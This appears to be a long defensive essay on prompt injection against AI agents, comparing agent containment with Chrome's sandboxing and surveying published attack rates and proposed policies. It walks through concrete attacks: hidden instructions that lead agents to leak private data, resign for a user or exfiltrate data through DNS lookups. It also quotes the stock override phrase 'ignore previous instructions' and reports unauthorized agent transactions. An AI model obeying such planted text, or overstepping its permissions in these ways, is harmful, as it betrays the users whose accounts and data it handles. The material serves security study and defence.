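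In December 2025, David C wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The article recommends something close to the strong assumption as a design standard. When an agent calls tools, developers should assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. The article also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no tools that the strangers shouldn't have. David C doesn't predict that every attack will succeed, and also recommends ways to make attacks harder.

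Christodorescu and colleagues are also closer to the strong assumption. They describe a growing line of work that treats the model as untrusted, "or at best, probabilistic". They think a defense should hold against worst-case attackers, who adapt to it and have unlimited computing power. They would still train models to resist injection, as one layer of defense among several.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adopts the weak assumption. Attackers usually try to get ChatGPT to send private information from a conversation to somebody else. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. For the rest, OpenAI relies on limits outside the model, such as Safe Url, which checks for information about to leave the conversation.

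### Why prompt injection has no clean fix

The NCSC's argument starts from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A poorly written website might look up a customer by pasting whatever a visitor types into a SQL command. An attacker can then type a name followed by their own command, and the database runs both commands.

Programmers can fix this completely with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains. This works because databases already process commands and data differently, so programmers only have to keep the two apart.

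A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence are both tokens that affect the prediction. Developers can make attacks harder by putting tags around the CV or training the model to give the recruiter's words priority. But both defences depend on what the model has learned, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

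David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities could repair Hardy's confused deputy, the compiler, but according to the NCSC article no equivalent repair exists for a language model, so organizations have to manage the remaining risk, and some should not use a model for the job at all. The article cites SQL injection as a warning. Websites adopted databases long before most adopted the fix for it, and better defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins.

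Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar point with an example from hardware. Processors can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there ever runs as code, and other defenses depend on this always working. They ask whether anyone could build such a defense on a marking that worked only with some probability. If a check stops 99% of unauthorized requests, attackers will look for the 1% it misses. They also doubt that perfectly separating instructions from data would be enough, because false claims could still deceive an agent that acts on what it reads.

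This argument means that nobody can guarantee a model's resistance, but it doesn't establish how often the model will fail, which has to be measured. People also have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, yet a competent human assistant can read a letter containing orders without obeying them.

Filters in front of the model can also be fooled. A filter that blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is easy to evade because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack that looked like an ordinary email about a company restructuring. The email listed plausible chores and stated that the reader's assistant was fully authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system, which would actually send them to the attacker. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails.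 To catch such an email, a filter has to recognize a lie, often without knowing anything about the company.

Results against known attacks can also make a defense look better than it is. The 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second* found that attackers can bypass published defenses against prompt injection by adapting to them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one way to bypass detectors that give a second model a secret key and ask it to repeat the key after reading a suspicious text. If the text contains an injection, the model should follow the injection instead of repeating the key. One such detector was nearly perfect against existing attacks. But the key is in the same context window as the attacker's text, so that text can get the model to both repeat the key and carry out the attacker's task.

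Chrome's developers faced a comparable problem with Spectre. They couldn't patch the flaw away, so they limited what an attacker could steal with it.

### How small failure rates add up

Even a model that is rarely fooled will eventually be fooled if it encounters enough attacks. If each hostile page has probability p of fooling the agent and the outcomes are independent, the agent resists n pages in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one page succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

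| Chance that one hostile page succeeds | 10 pages | 100 pages | 1,000 pages | 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each hostile page has a 0.1% chance of fooling the model, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 pages. Few individuals would encounter that many, because most web pages aren't attacks, but a company's agent would across its million users.

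Real attacks aren't independent, because the result of one attempt is evidence about whether the next will succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports a larger gap for the next version, Opus 4.6, when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, independent attempts would almost certainly produce a success well before the hundredth, but the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

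A likely reason is that some situations are easy to exploit, while in others every attack fails no matter how many times the attacker tries. The formula therefore tends to overstate how much an attacker gains by persisting, though 63% and 78.6% are still bad odds for the user.

Dependence between users is more worrying. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one person's agent will probably work on many others. Suppose a million users' agents each meet one hostile page, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of being fooled. On average, 1,000 agents will be fooled, whether or not the outcomes are related. If the outcomes are independent, the number will almost always be close to 1,000. If they all depend on whether the attacker has found the right wording, there may be no victims 999 times out of 1,000 and a million victims the other time.

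The average chance that an attack succeeds is enough to calculate the expected loss, which is the number of hostile pages times that chance times the damage from each success. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 hostile pages, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and each success costs the user $2,000. The expected loss is $2,000. Robustness, meaning the model's own resistance to attacks, lowers the chance of success, while containment lowers the damage. A tenfold improvement in either cuts the expected loss to $200, and a tenfold improvement in both cuts it to $20.

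Robustness and containment are interchangeable on paper, but they differ when an attacker finds something new. Suppose someone discovers a wording that works half the time, like the restructuring email. Without containment, the expected loss jumps to $1 million, and the earlier work on robustness doesn't help against this attack. If containment has cut the damage per success to $200, the expected loss is $100,000. That is still a lot, but the tenfold reduction remains because it doesn't depend on whether the model is fooled. It does depend on the containment software working, and Chrome's history shows that such software has bugs too.

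Containment can also reduce the number of attacks. David C expects that attackers will usually need several tries to get an injection right, and recommends logging failed tool calls as an early sign of trouble. An operator can detect a fooled agent from its repeated requests for things it isn't allowed to have, much as Chrome can detect a compromised renderer from a forged request.

Expected loss is a less useful measure when money can't repair the harm. If an agent leaks someone's medical records, nobody can make them private again, even if the average loss is low.

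### How often attacks succeed against current models

AI companies publish results on prompt injection in system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests earlier in the year. The attackers tried to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money during coding, computer use and other tool use. With OpenAI's safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

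*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the results that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 97.13% robust to indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5. None of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection.

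| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the attacks and safeguards may have differed. They also aren't the chance that a given user will suffer a break-in. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about the percentages OpenAI gave in August for GPT-5.6 Sol, including a 3.77% success rate for indirect attacks. A user's risk also depends on how many attacks the agent meets and how good they are.

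If attempts were independent, the 2.0% for Opus 5 would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt, and Astra's 8.5% to about 0.6%. So the 0.1% in the earlier example is close to the best of these rates. But people wrote the Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's test months before Astra came out, and an attacker who can experiment on Astra itself might do better.

The 0% is impressive compared with the results for the earlier Opus 4.5. Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each browser environment, and measured a success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with safeguards. But 129 scenarios is a small number. If they were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Results in one setting also may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against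 Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed, while the same number on a graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards.

Companies have begun to publish more useful figures on prompt injection. VentureBeat compared models from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported how attacks' success rates rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks and Google published no injection benchmark. OpenAI's figures for Astra now cover up to 15 attempts.

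### The case for relying on the model

Someone who doubts the need for assume-compromise design can point to how quickly these rates are falling. The improvement comes from training against deliberate attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this training for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a model to write injections, rewarding it when they succeeded. This attacker could test a draft in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before choosing a final attack.

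In one case, OpenAI's attacker wrote an email telling the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on attacks that had worked, and released one to all Atlas users. Its attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to users. OpenAI can also strengthen every copy of the agent at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

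Another OpenAI test suggests that the gains extend beyond familiar injections. Agents did a browsing task with access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

Social engineering is the manipulation of people into giving up secrets or access. OpenAI expects "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist it better than a human agent. Businesses already give human staff access to customer records and company money. If a model becomes harder to deceive than those staff, it seems odd to give it less authority.

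Containment also makes an agent less useful when nobody is attacking. Christodorescu and colleagues note that giving an agent more access makes it better at its tasks, while least privilege requires restricting that access. Suppose a user asks an agent to read an email from a plumber and put the appointment in the calendar. If the model's privileges drop to the sender's, the agent loses access to the calendar as soon as it reads the email, because the plumber has no access to it. This rule blocks an attacker, but it also blocks a harmless task that the user requested.

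This is a good argument against applying the strong assumption to every action, but a less convincing one for having no containment. OpenAI adds that using such an intelligent model is "not always feasible or cost-effective", so many agents will run on cheaper models. It also wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. More capable models aren't always harder to fool. TechRepublic reports that indirect attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against Terra and Luna, two models in the same family that scored lower on OpenAI's medical benchmarks.

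Limits on an agent are also useful when there is no attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. Even with instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Astra made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3%. A spending limit would cap the cost of those mistakes too.

### Is a fooled agent like a fooled employee?

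OpenAI explains its approach by comparing an agent with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Customers may lie about a missing refund or make threats. The employer provides rules and training but still expects someone to mislead the worker, so its software limits how much each customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a person in the agent's position would have.

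Comparing an agent to an employee helps because it doesn't require anyone to separate instructions from data. A refund limit works whether the customer planted a command or just told a lie. The comparison also supports a moderate conclusion, since employers limit what they trust their staff with but don't treat them all as enemies.

But a refund desk is an easy case because the job is narrow, every refund is a known dollar amount, and the company that sets the limit also bears the loss. A browser agent may have access to its user's email and bank account, and its task changes with every request. A developer can cap refunds at $50 but can't set a similar dollar limit on reading an inbox. If the agent leaks something private, the user suffers most of the harm, even though the company that made the agent chose many of its limits.

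OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams has another weakness. Unlike a fraudster, someone attacking an agent can often practise on an exact copy of the victim, trying thousands of wordings on the same model in private, as OpenAI's automated attacker does in its simulator. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that attackers can use search and optimization to find inputs that look harmless but make a model break its rules. Such an input need not resemble a scam, and a person reading it might notice nothing wrong. A simple example is a hidden sentence in a candidate's CV, which a human recruiter would never see.

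Employees' mistakes are also more independent of one another than a model's. A worker who falls for a story may be suspicious the next time or warn colleagues, some of whom wouldn't have believed it anyway. If a customer finds a wording that works on the shop's refund agent, they can post it on a forum, and thousands of others can use it that afternoon. The shop's estimate that one customer in 100 would succeed is then useless, and its losses approach the $500,000 it would have planned for under the strong assumption. A $50 limit per customer doesn't prevent this, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds, after which a person has to take over.

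## Which parts of a browser correspond to the parts of an agent?

Engineers who want to model an agent on Chrome's design have to decide which part to treat as compromised, which part to trust, and what to keep on each side of the boundary. Browser makers have largely settled these questions. W3C, which sets web standards, describes the same division in Chromium, Firefox and Apple's WebKit, where a privileged process enforces policy and sandboxed processes handle web content. The sandboxed processes are valuable for "constraining what follows if compromise occurs".

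Researchers who apply this idea to agents usually distrust the model and trust the harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the model to a computer user who may be tricked, and the harness to the operating system's kernel, which has to keep the machine secure anyway. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) assumes that an attacker can get the model to follow any instruction it reads, and relies on the harness to limit the consequences.

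| Browser | Agent | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Model | Both process strangers' content, so designers can assume an attacker controls the output | A renderer needs little authority, but an agent needs the user's |
| Browser process | Harness | Both hold secrets and carry out requests | The browser process can tell which site's renderer sent a request |
| Request between processes | Tool call | Trusted code can check both before acting | A click has no fixed meaning |
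| Site | Source of text | Both are a basis for deciding what to trust | One site can contain text from many people |
| Process memory | Context window | An attacker who gets in may reach everything inside | Text in the window can also influence what the agent does next |

### The model and the renderer

The comparison works best if designers assume that an attacker chooses the model's output. They then only have to look at which requests the trusted code will accept.

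The two kinds of takeover are otherwise quite different. An attacker needs only the right text to fool a model, whereas capturing a renderer requires an exploitable bug, which Chrome's developers can fix once they find it. But a captured renderer is more dangerous in one respect, because the attacker can run machine code in it and send the browser process any message at any time. A fooled model still only produces text, and the harness acts on that text only if it forms a valid tool call.

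Recovery is also harder for an agent. The browser process can shut down a misbehaving renderer and start a clean one. A harness can throw away the context window, but many agents save notes for later sessions. Pirch and colleagues warn that text planted by an attacker may end up in those notes and influence the agent long after the original page is gone.

### The harness and the browser process

Like the browser process, a harness can keep secrets away from the part that reads web pages. In Google's Chrome agent, for example, the model has no direct access to stored passwords, and the agent asks the user before it signs in to a site with the password manager (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

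Keeping the password from an agent protects less than it does in a browser, because a fooled agent doesn't need the password to order from a shop where the user is already signed in.

The harness also has to check every request, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks were part of individual tools. If the file tool refused to write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the shell, which runs operating-system commands. The paper also looked inside coding agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. The count doesn't measure risk, because it weights minor and vital mechanisms equally, but the route through the shell is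 a specific security hole that browser engineers would recognize.

In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source browsers with built-in agents and seven browser extensions that add an agent. These products generally keep the code that takes the user's instructions and contacts the model in trusted processes, separate from the renderers. Lee and colleagues assumed that an attacker had captured the renderer showing the attacker's own page. From that renderer, they sent the trusted code a forged message that looked like a new task from the user.

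In eight of the nine products, the forged task reached the model. The attacker could then read other websites through the agent, and in some products could also click and type on them. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would have needed a second bug to escape the sandbox. In all nine products, a compromised renderer could also read data the agent had stored, such as chat histories or the keys used for paid access to the model.

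Lee and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on an old version of Chromium with known bugs, but new bugs of this kind are not rare. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers disclosed an average of at least one bug every two months that let an attacker run code in a renderer.

The cause was similar to that of Chrome's old flaw with website databases, where trusted code believed a renderer's claim about who was asking. The browser process already had a reliable record of each message's sender, and Lee and colleagues recommend that agents check it. This check would stop forged tasks but not a prompt injection, which reaches the model in a page the agent was supposed to read.

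### What a tool call leaves out

When a renderer asks for bank.example's cookies, the browser process can tell exactly what the request would do. The effects of many tool calls are less clear. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click may open another page, send a request to a different site or delete an account. The effect depends on the page's scripts and the site's servers, so the harness can't predict it. Allowing every click would let some harmful ones through, while asking the user about each one would mean the agent saved them little or no work.

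The harness can use the page's code to work out part of what a click would do. A link can open an address and a form can submit what someone has typed, but a plain heading can do neither. Iqbal's harness therefore rejects a click on a heading that isn't part of a link or button, whatever instructions the heading contains. The code shows what kind of action a button performs, but not whether pressing it would order a book or close an account.

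Tool calls also lack a reliable record of the sender, which Chrome uses to reject evil.example's request for the bank's cookies. All tool calls come from the same model, so if it has read the user's request and five web pages, a call to send an email may result from any of them, or from several together.

Some browser protections depend on a person performing each action. For example, a browser may require a real click before a page can open a pop-up window, and it asks the user before a page can use the camera. Chromium's engineers have tried to stop captured renderers from faking such clicks, but their threat model lists part of that work as unfinished. An agent makes the problem worse because it clicks on pages as part of its normal operation. Iqbal notes that these checks assume a user who sees the page and performs the action, which is no longer true when an agent controls the browser.

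### Why a site is the wrong unit

Site Isolation uses the web address to decide which data belong together, but the address is a poor guide to who wrote a piece of text. Zverev and colleagues give the example of a shop whose pages contain the owner's product descriptions, customers' reviews and the user's private messages. All of this text comes from one origin, and only the shop's operator can tell who wrote each part.

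Mixing customers' reviews into a web page does little harm in an ordinary browser, because websites remove any code from the reviews and display only text. But a review in plain English can get an agent to buy something, and it contains no code to remove.

Advertisers and other outside companies add still more text. According to figures Iqbal cites, third parties appear on 92% of web pages, and the median site among the top thousand includes 66. When a third party's script adds an element to a page, the browser treats it as the site's own. Iqbal traced the scripts on 1,270 pages and found that the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site being visited.

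The browser is working as intended, because the site's owner chose to include the script, and including a script on the web gives it the site's authority. Browsers have never needed to distinguish an advertiser's sentence from the shop's to enforce the same-origin policy, so they don't keep the record of each sentence's source that an agent would need.

A site is also too narrow a unit for much of what users want. Someone buying a laptop might ask an agent to collect specifications from several shops and put them in a note-taking app on another site. Zverev and colleagues therefore argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect users. It would interfere with the laptop comparison and still let a fooled agent copy the user's account details into a public comment on the same site.

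### Everything in one context window

The closest precedent for the context window is the rule Chromium engineers adopted after Spectre to keep sensitive data from other sites out of any process that runs an untrusted site's scripts. A similar rule for agents would keep private data out of any context window that contains untrusted text, because that text may affect how the model uses anything else in the window.

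Hostile text in the context window can do more than a Spectre attack, which only reads memory. The text can also influence the next tool call, so an attacker may get the model to pick out a secret and send it somewhere.

Chrome could put sites in separate processes because operating systems already isolated processes from each other. Nothing comparable separates text inside a context window. Pirch and colleagues looked for isolation in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and three similar agents. All four put trusted and untrusted text in the same context, and the results of one tool stayed there while the agent used the next.

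Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only the data it needs. Other designs go further and keep untrusted pages away from the model that plans the work. But some tasks require combining data from different sources, such as comparing two laptops using information from two shops.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often data crosses from one site to another through this shared history. In each run, the user had the agent do a task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account. The user then gave it an ordinary task on a second site, where an attacker had planted instructions to reveal that information. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Most of the pages were imitations, and no real accounts were at risk.

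In OpenAI's Atlas browser, the data leaked in about two thirds of 150 runs. When the second page was an imitation Google Form, the data leaked in 29 of 30 runs, perhaps because a form that asks for personal details looks normal. These rates are probably out of date, because Atlas was using GPT-5.5 and newer models resist injection better. But the attacks were fairly simple and written by hand. In the open-source browsers, attacks that a program had refined over several rounds generally worked more often.

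In one test without an attacker, the second page contained a frame from another site with private data, and the user asked BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers, to summarize the page in a text box. In every run, the agent copied data from the frame into the surrounding page. Site Isolation would otherwise have kept the frame's contents out of that page's renderer. The user had asked for a summary of everything on the page, so it's hard to blame the model much. Sites can also forbid other pages from framing them, which would prevent this leak. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and nobody had planted instructions.

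### Authority and the developer-tools exception

A renderer needs very little authority, so Chrome's designers could take away its access to files and other sites' cookies without making it much worse at displaying pages.

An agent is useful largely because it can do what its user can do. Parker describes an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and adds them to a shopping cart on another site. If an attacker compromises an unrestricted agent, Parker writes, the result is "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". The attacker's page remains confined to its own renderer, but the agent can read the user's email and send it to the attacker. Chrome addresses this with Agent Origin Sets, which limit the sites the agent can use for a given task.

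Chrome's developer tools, which let programmers inspect a page and change it while it runs, already had this much access. According to Chromium's threat model, an attacker who controlled the tools' interface would get the cookies and stored data of every origin in the page, and could run scripts in any of its frames. The interface runs in a renderer, but the engineers concluded that treating this renderer as untrustworthy would add no real protection for the same-origin policy.

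Chrome's engineers made an exception to assume-compromise design for the renderer that runs the developer tools, because it was too powerful to contain. They declared it trusted, so the browser process accepts its claim to act for example.com, a claim it would reject from an ordinary renderer. Chrome relies on keeping attackers' code away from this renderer, so it always runs the developer tools in a separate process from web pages.

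A browsing agent has similar power, but it can't meet that condition because it has to read web pages to do its job. The developer tools also display text from web pages, but their code treats it as text to show the programmer, while a model may act on it.

Other programs can use the same abilities through a remote debugging connection, and many agents operate Chrome this way. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI systems that search the browser's code for bugs, doesn't count attacks that require such a connection as security bugs. That exclusion made sense when the connected program was a programmer's own tool.

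Google's *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026) announced in May the stable release of a tool that lets coding agents inspect and control a live browser. According to Google's setup instructions, an agent can attach to a Chrome window the user already has open once the user clicks Allow. Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* warns that an agent connected to a signed-in session "can effectively act on your behalf". The risk is modest for a programmer testing their own website in an empty browser profile. But in a browser signed in to email and a bank, a model that reads web pages written by strangers gets access that Chrome's developers had reserved for a part of the browser they trusted completely.

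### Trail of Bits' attacks on agentic browsers

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed what happens when browsers add an agent without isolating it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones, areas between which data should pass only under control:

- the chat context, which includes the conversation and the agent's working state
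- third-party servers, mainly those that run the model
- browsing origins, meaning each website and the user's private data there
- the external network, which includes attackers' pages and documents

Each tool moves data between zones. Trail of Bits identified four kinds of violation, which attackers can combine.

| Violation | What happens | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text enters the chat context | The agent stated that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
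| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent read a page on a service where the user was signed in |
| Reverse context in | The chat context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent signed the user in to the attacker's account |
| Context out | Data from the chat context reaches the external network | The agent opened a web address that contained the user's name |

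Trail of Bits did not name the browsers, because the companies declined to coordinate on disclosure, and it gave no success rates. The tests therefore show that these attacks worked on real products, but not how often they work or whether they still do.

The Gagarin attack resembles cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into another site's page and can change what visitors see. The false claim came from a document the agent had read. The document also caused the agent to give a harmless description when the user asked for a summary, so the user wouldn't notice anything wrong.

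In the attack on the user's login, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the agent opened a sign-in link for the attacker's account. If the user then mistook the account for their own and typed anything into it, the attacker could read it.

Another attack resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request with the user's login attached. The agent read a hostile document, fetched a page from a service where the user was signed in, and leaked a name from that page. This is worse than an ordinary forged request because a browser normally keeps the reply from the attacker, but the agent read it and passed it on. The secret codes that sites put in their pages to stop forged requests wouldn't help much, because an agent can load the page that contains the code.

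Restricting where the agent could send data was not enough to stop leaks. Trail of Bits got information out by having the agent look up a nonexistent address that contained the stolen data under a permitted domain. Anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read it. In another test, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalized results, and included it in an address it opened on the attacker's site.

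Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that isn't signed in to anything. This would prevent data theft from the user's accounts, but it would also prevent the agent from using them. For the longer term, the company proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents.

Neither boundary fits the attack on Instagram very well. Trail of Bits sent a direct message containing instructions to a user, who then asked the agent to summarize the latest message or the Instagram page. The agent followed the instructions and collected the names of contacts or pieces of other conversations. If the agent had a tool for using the page, it could send this data to the attacker in an Instagram chat. In that case, the hostile text, the private data and the channel for sending it out were all on one site, which the user had asked the agent to read.

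## How can a fooled agent be kept away from unrelated sites and data?

An agent filling a supermarket cart doesn't need to read its user's email. But if it works in the user's own browser, it usually can, because the user is signed in to both the supermarket's site and the email account. Browser makers and researchers have proposed several rules to remove this unneeded access. Some limit which sites an agent may use for a task, and others limit what it may do after it has read text from an untrusted source.

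Suppose a user asks an agent to read a soup recipe on recipes.example and put the ingredients in a cart at supermarket.example. The user is signed in to the supermarket, to webmail and to a bank. An attacker runs the recipe site and has hidden instructions for the agent in the page. The attacker wants to steal the user's email, learn the home address stored in the supermarket account, or sell the user overpriced stock cubes. The task is hard to secure because the agent has to carry information from a stranger's page to a site where it can act with the user's authority.

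### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

In the design Parker describes, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from origins on the first list, and may also click and type on pages from origins on the second. A gating function, separate from the model that plans the task, decides whether each origin the model proposes is relevant to the user's request. This function doesn't receive web content, so the recipe page can't give it instructions directly.

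For the soup, recipes.example would go on the readable list and supermarket.example on the writable one, with webmail and the bank on neither. The agent could fill the cart without interrupting the user, but would ask for permission before paying. If the agent tried to open webmail because of the hidden text, the gating function should block it, since the task doesn't require email. The agent also couldn't type the user's home address into a comment box on the recipe site, because it may only read there.

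Chrome can enforce part of this by withholding data from the model. If the recipe page contains an advertisement in a frame from an unlisted origin, Chrome shows the advertisement to the user but not to the model. This keeps some hostile text from reaching the model. It would probably also have prevented the leak in which BrowserOS copied private data from a frame into the surrounding page.

A task may turn out to need an origin that isn't on either list. If the model proposes one, Chrome opens the page only after a check by a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that compares actions with the user's goal. The same check applies if a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself. Users can share an open page with the agent, but the agent can't use that page to add origins without the gating function's approval.

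Web addresses need a separate check because they can carry data. If the agent opens evil.example/soup?home=12-elm-street, whoever runs evil.example can read the street address in the server's log. Chrome therefore uses ordinary code to allow only known, public web addresses when the model writes them itself.

Code can enforce the lists, but a model helps decide what goes on them. Suppose the recipe page includes a claim that the second half of the recipe is on evil.example, and the agent proposes that origin. The gating function might accept it, since its only information is that the user wants soup ingredients and the agent is trying to open another site. An attacker could make this more likely by registering a domain name that sounds like a cooking site.

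Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome initially tracked only the writable list. Presumably the agent could act on any site it could read, so the hidden text could get it to return to the recipe site and type the home address there. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, in January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported.

Google hasn't made clear whether Chrome now keeps both lists. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes limiting the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but does not mention a separate readable list. In Chromium's source code (Chromium, 2025), a check on agents moving between origins and a prompt before the agent opens a sensitive site are both on by default. A setting that would make Chrome confirm each new origin is off. According to comments in the code, Chrome would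 normally get this confirmation from a server, and engineers can also run the check in a trial mode that only logs the answers. Google can change such settings remotely, so a particular user's browser may not follow these defaults.

### An extended same-origin policy

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that doesn't require a model to judge what is relevant. The harness keeps a list of the origins of all pages the agent has loaded and all files in the chat, counting each file as a separate origin. The length of the list determines what the agent may request:

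- If the list is empty, the agent may open any address.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- If it contains several, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

This rule stops the soup task halfway, because once the agent has read recipes.example, it can't open the supermarket's site. It can't open webmail either, so the attacker can't get the user's email. But the agent can still send requests to recipes.example, which the attacker runs. If the user mentioned a home address earlier in the chat, the hidden text could get the agent to include it in one of those requests.

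Web search is awkward under this policy because one page of results contains text from many sites, and attackers can use a search to send data out. Trail of Bits would allow a search only while the list is empty, and would treat the results as coming from several origins. Taken literally, this rule would let the agent search for a soup recipe but not open any of the results. The user would have to open one and start a new chat.

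Trail of Bits describes the policy as a long-term idea that needs more research. Wang and colleagues built a more permissive version, SOPGuard, for the BrowserOS browser. Besides the leaks in Atlas, they had found leaks on Perplexity's Comet browser in more than half of the runs with each of three models from spring 2026.

SOPGuard records the origin of every piece of data the agent reads. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origin with the page's. If they differ, it pauses and prompts the user for approval. In the soup task, the user would have to approve typing the ingredients into the supermarket's search box.

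The difficult part is tracing where a text came from after the agent has summarized or combined its sources. The safest method is to label everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited, which is roughly how Trail of Bits' list works. Wang and colleagues rejected this method because it causes many false alarms. For example, if an agent read the recipe and later copied text from one supermarket page to another, it would trigger a warning even though the text never left the supermarket's site.

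SOPGuard instead has the agent's own model label which earlier data it used. With GPT-5.4, these labels scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for agreement with human annotators, even when the data came from ten origins. In the researchers' benchmark, SOPGuard stopped every unapproved leak and lengthened tasks by only 2 to 6%. But it relies on the model to label its sources accurately even though the model may have been fooled, and under the strong assumption, the attacker chooses the labels too.

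### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of powers instead of sites. Chromium's Rule of 2 for browser code was one of its models. Meta advises that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
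- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

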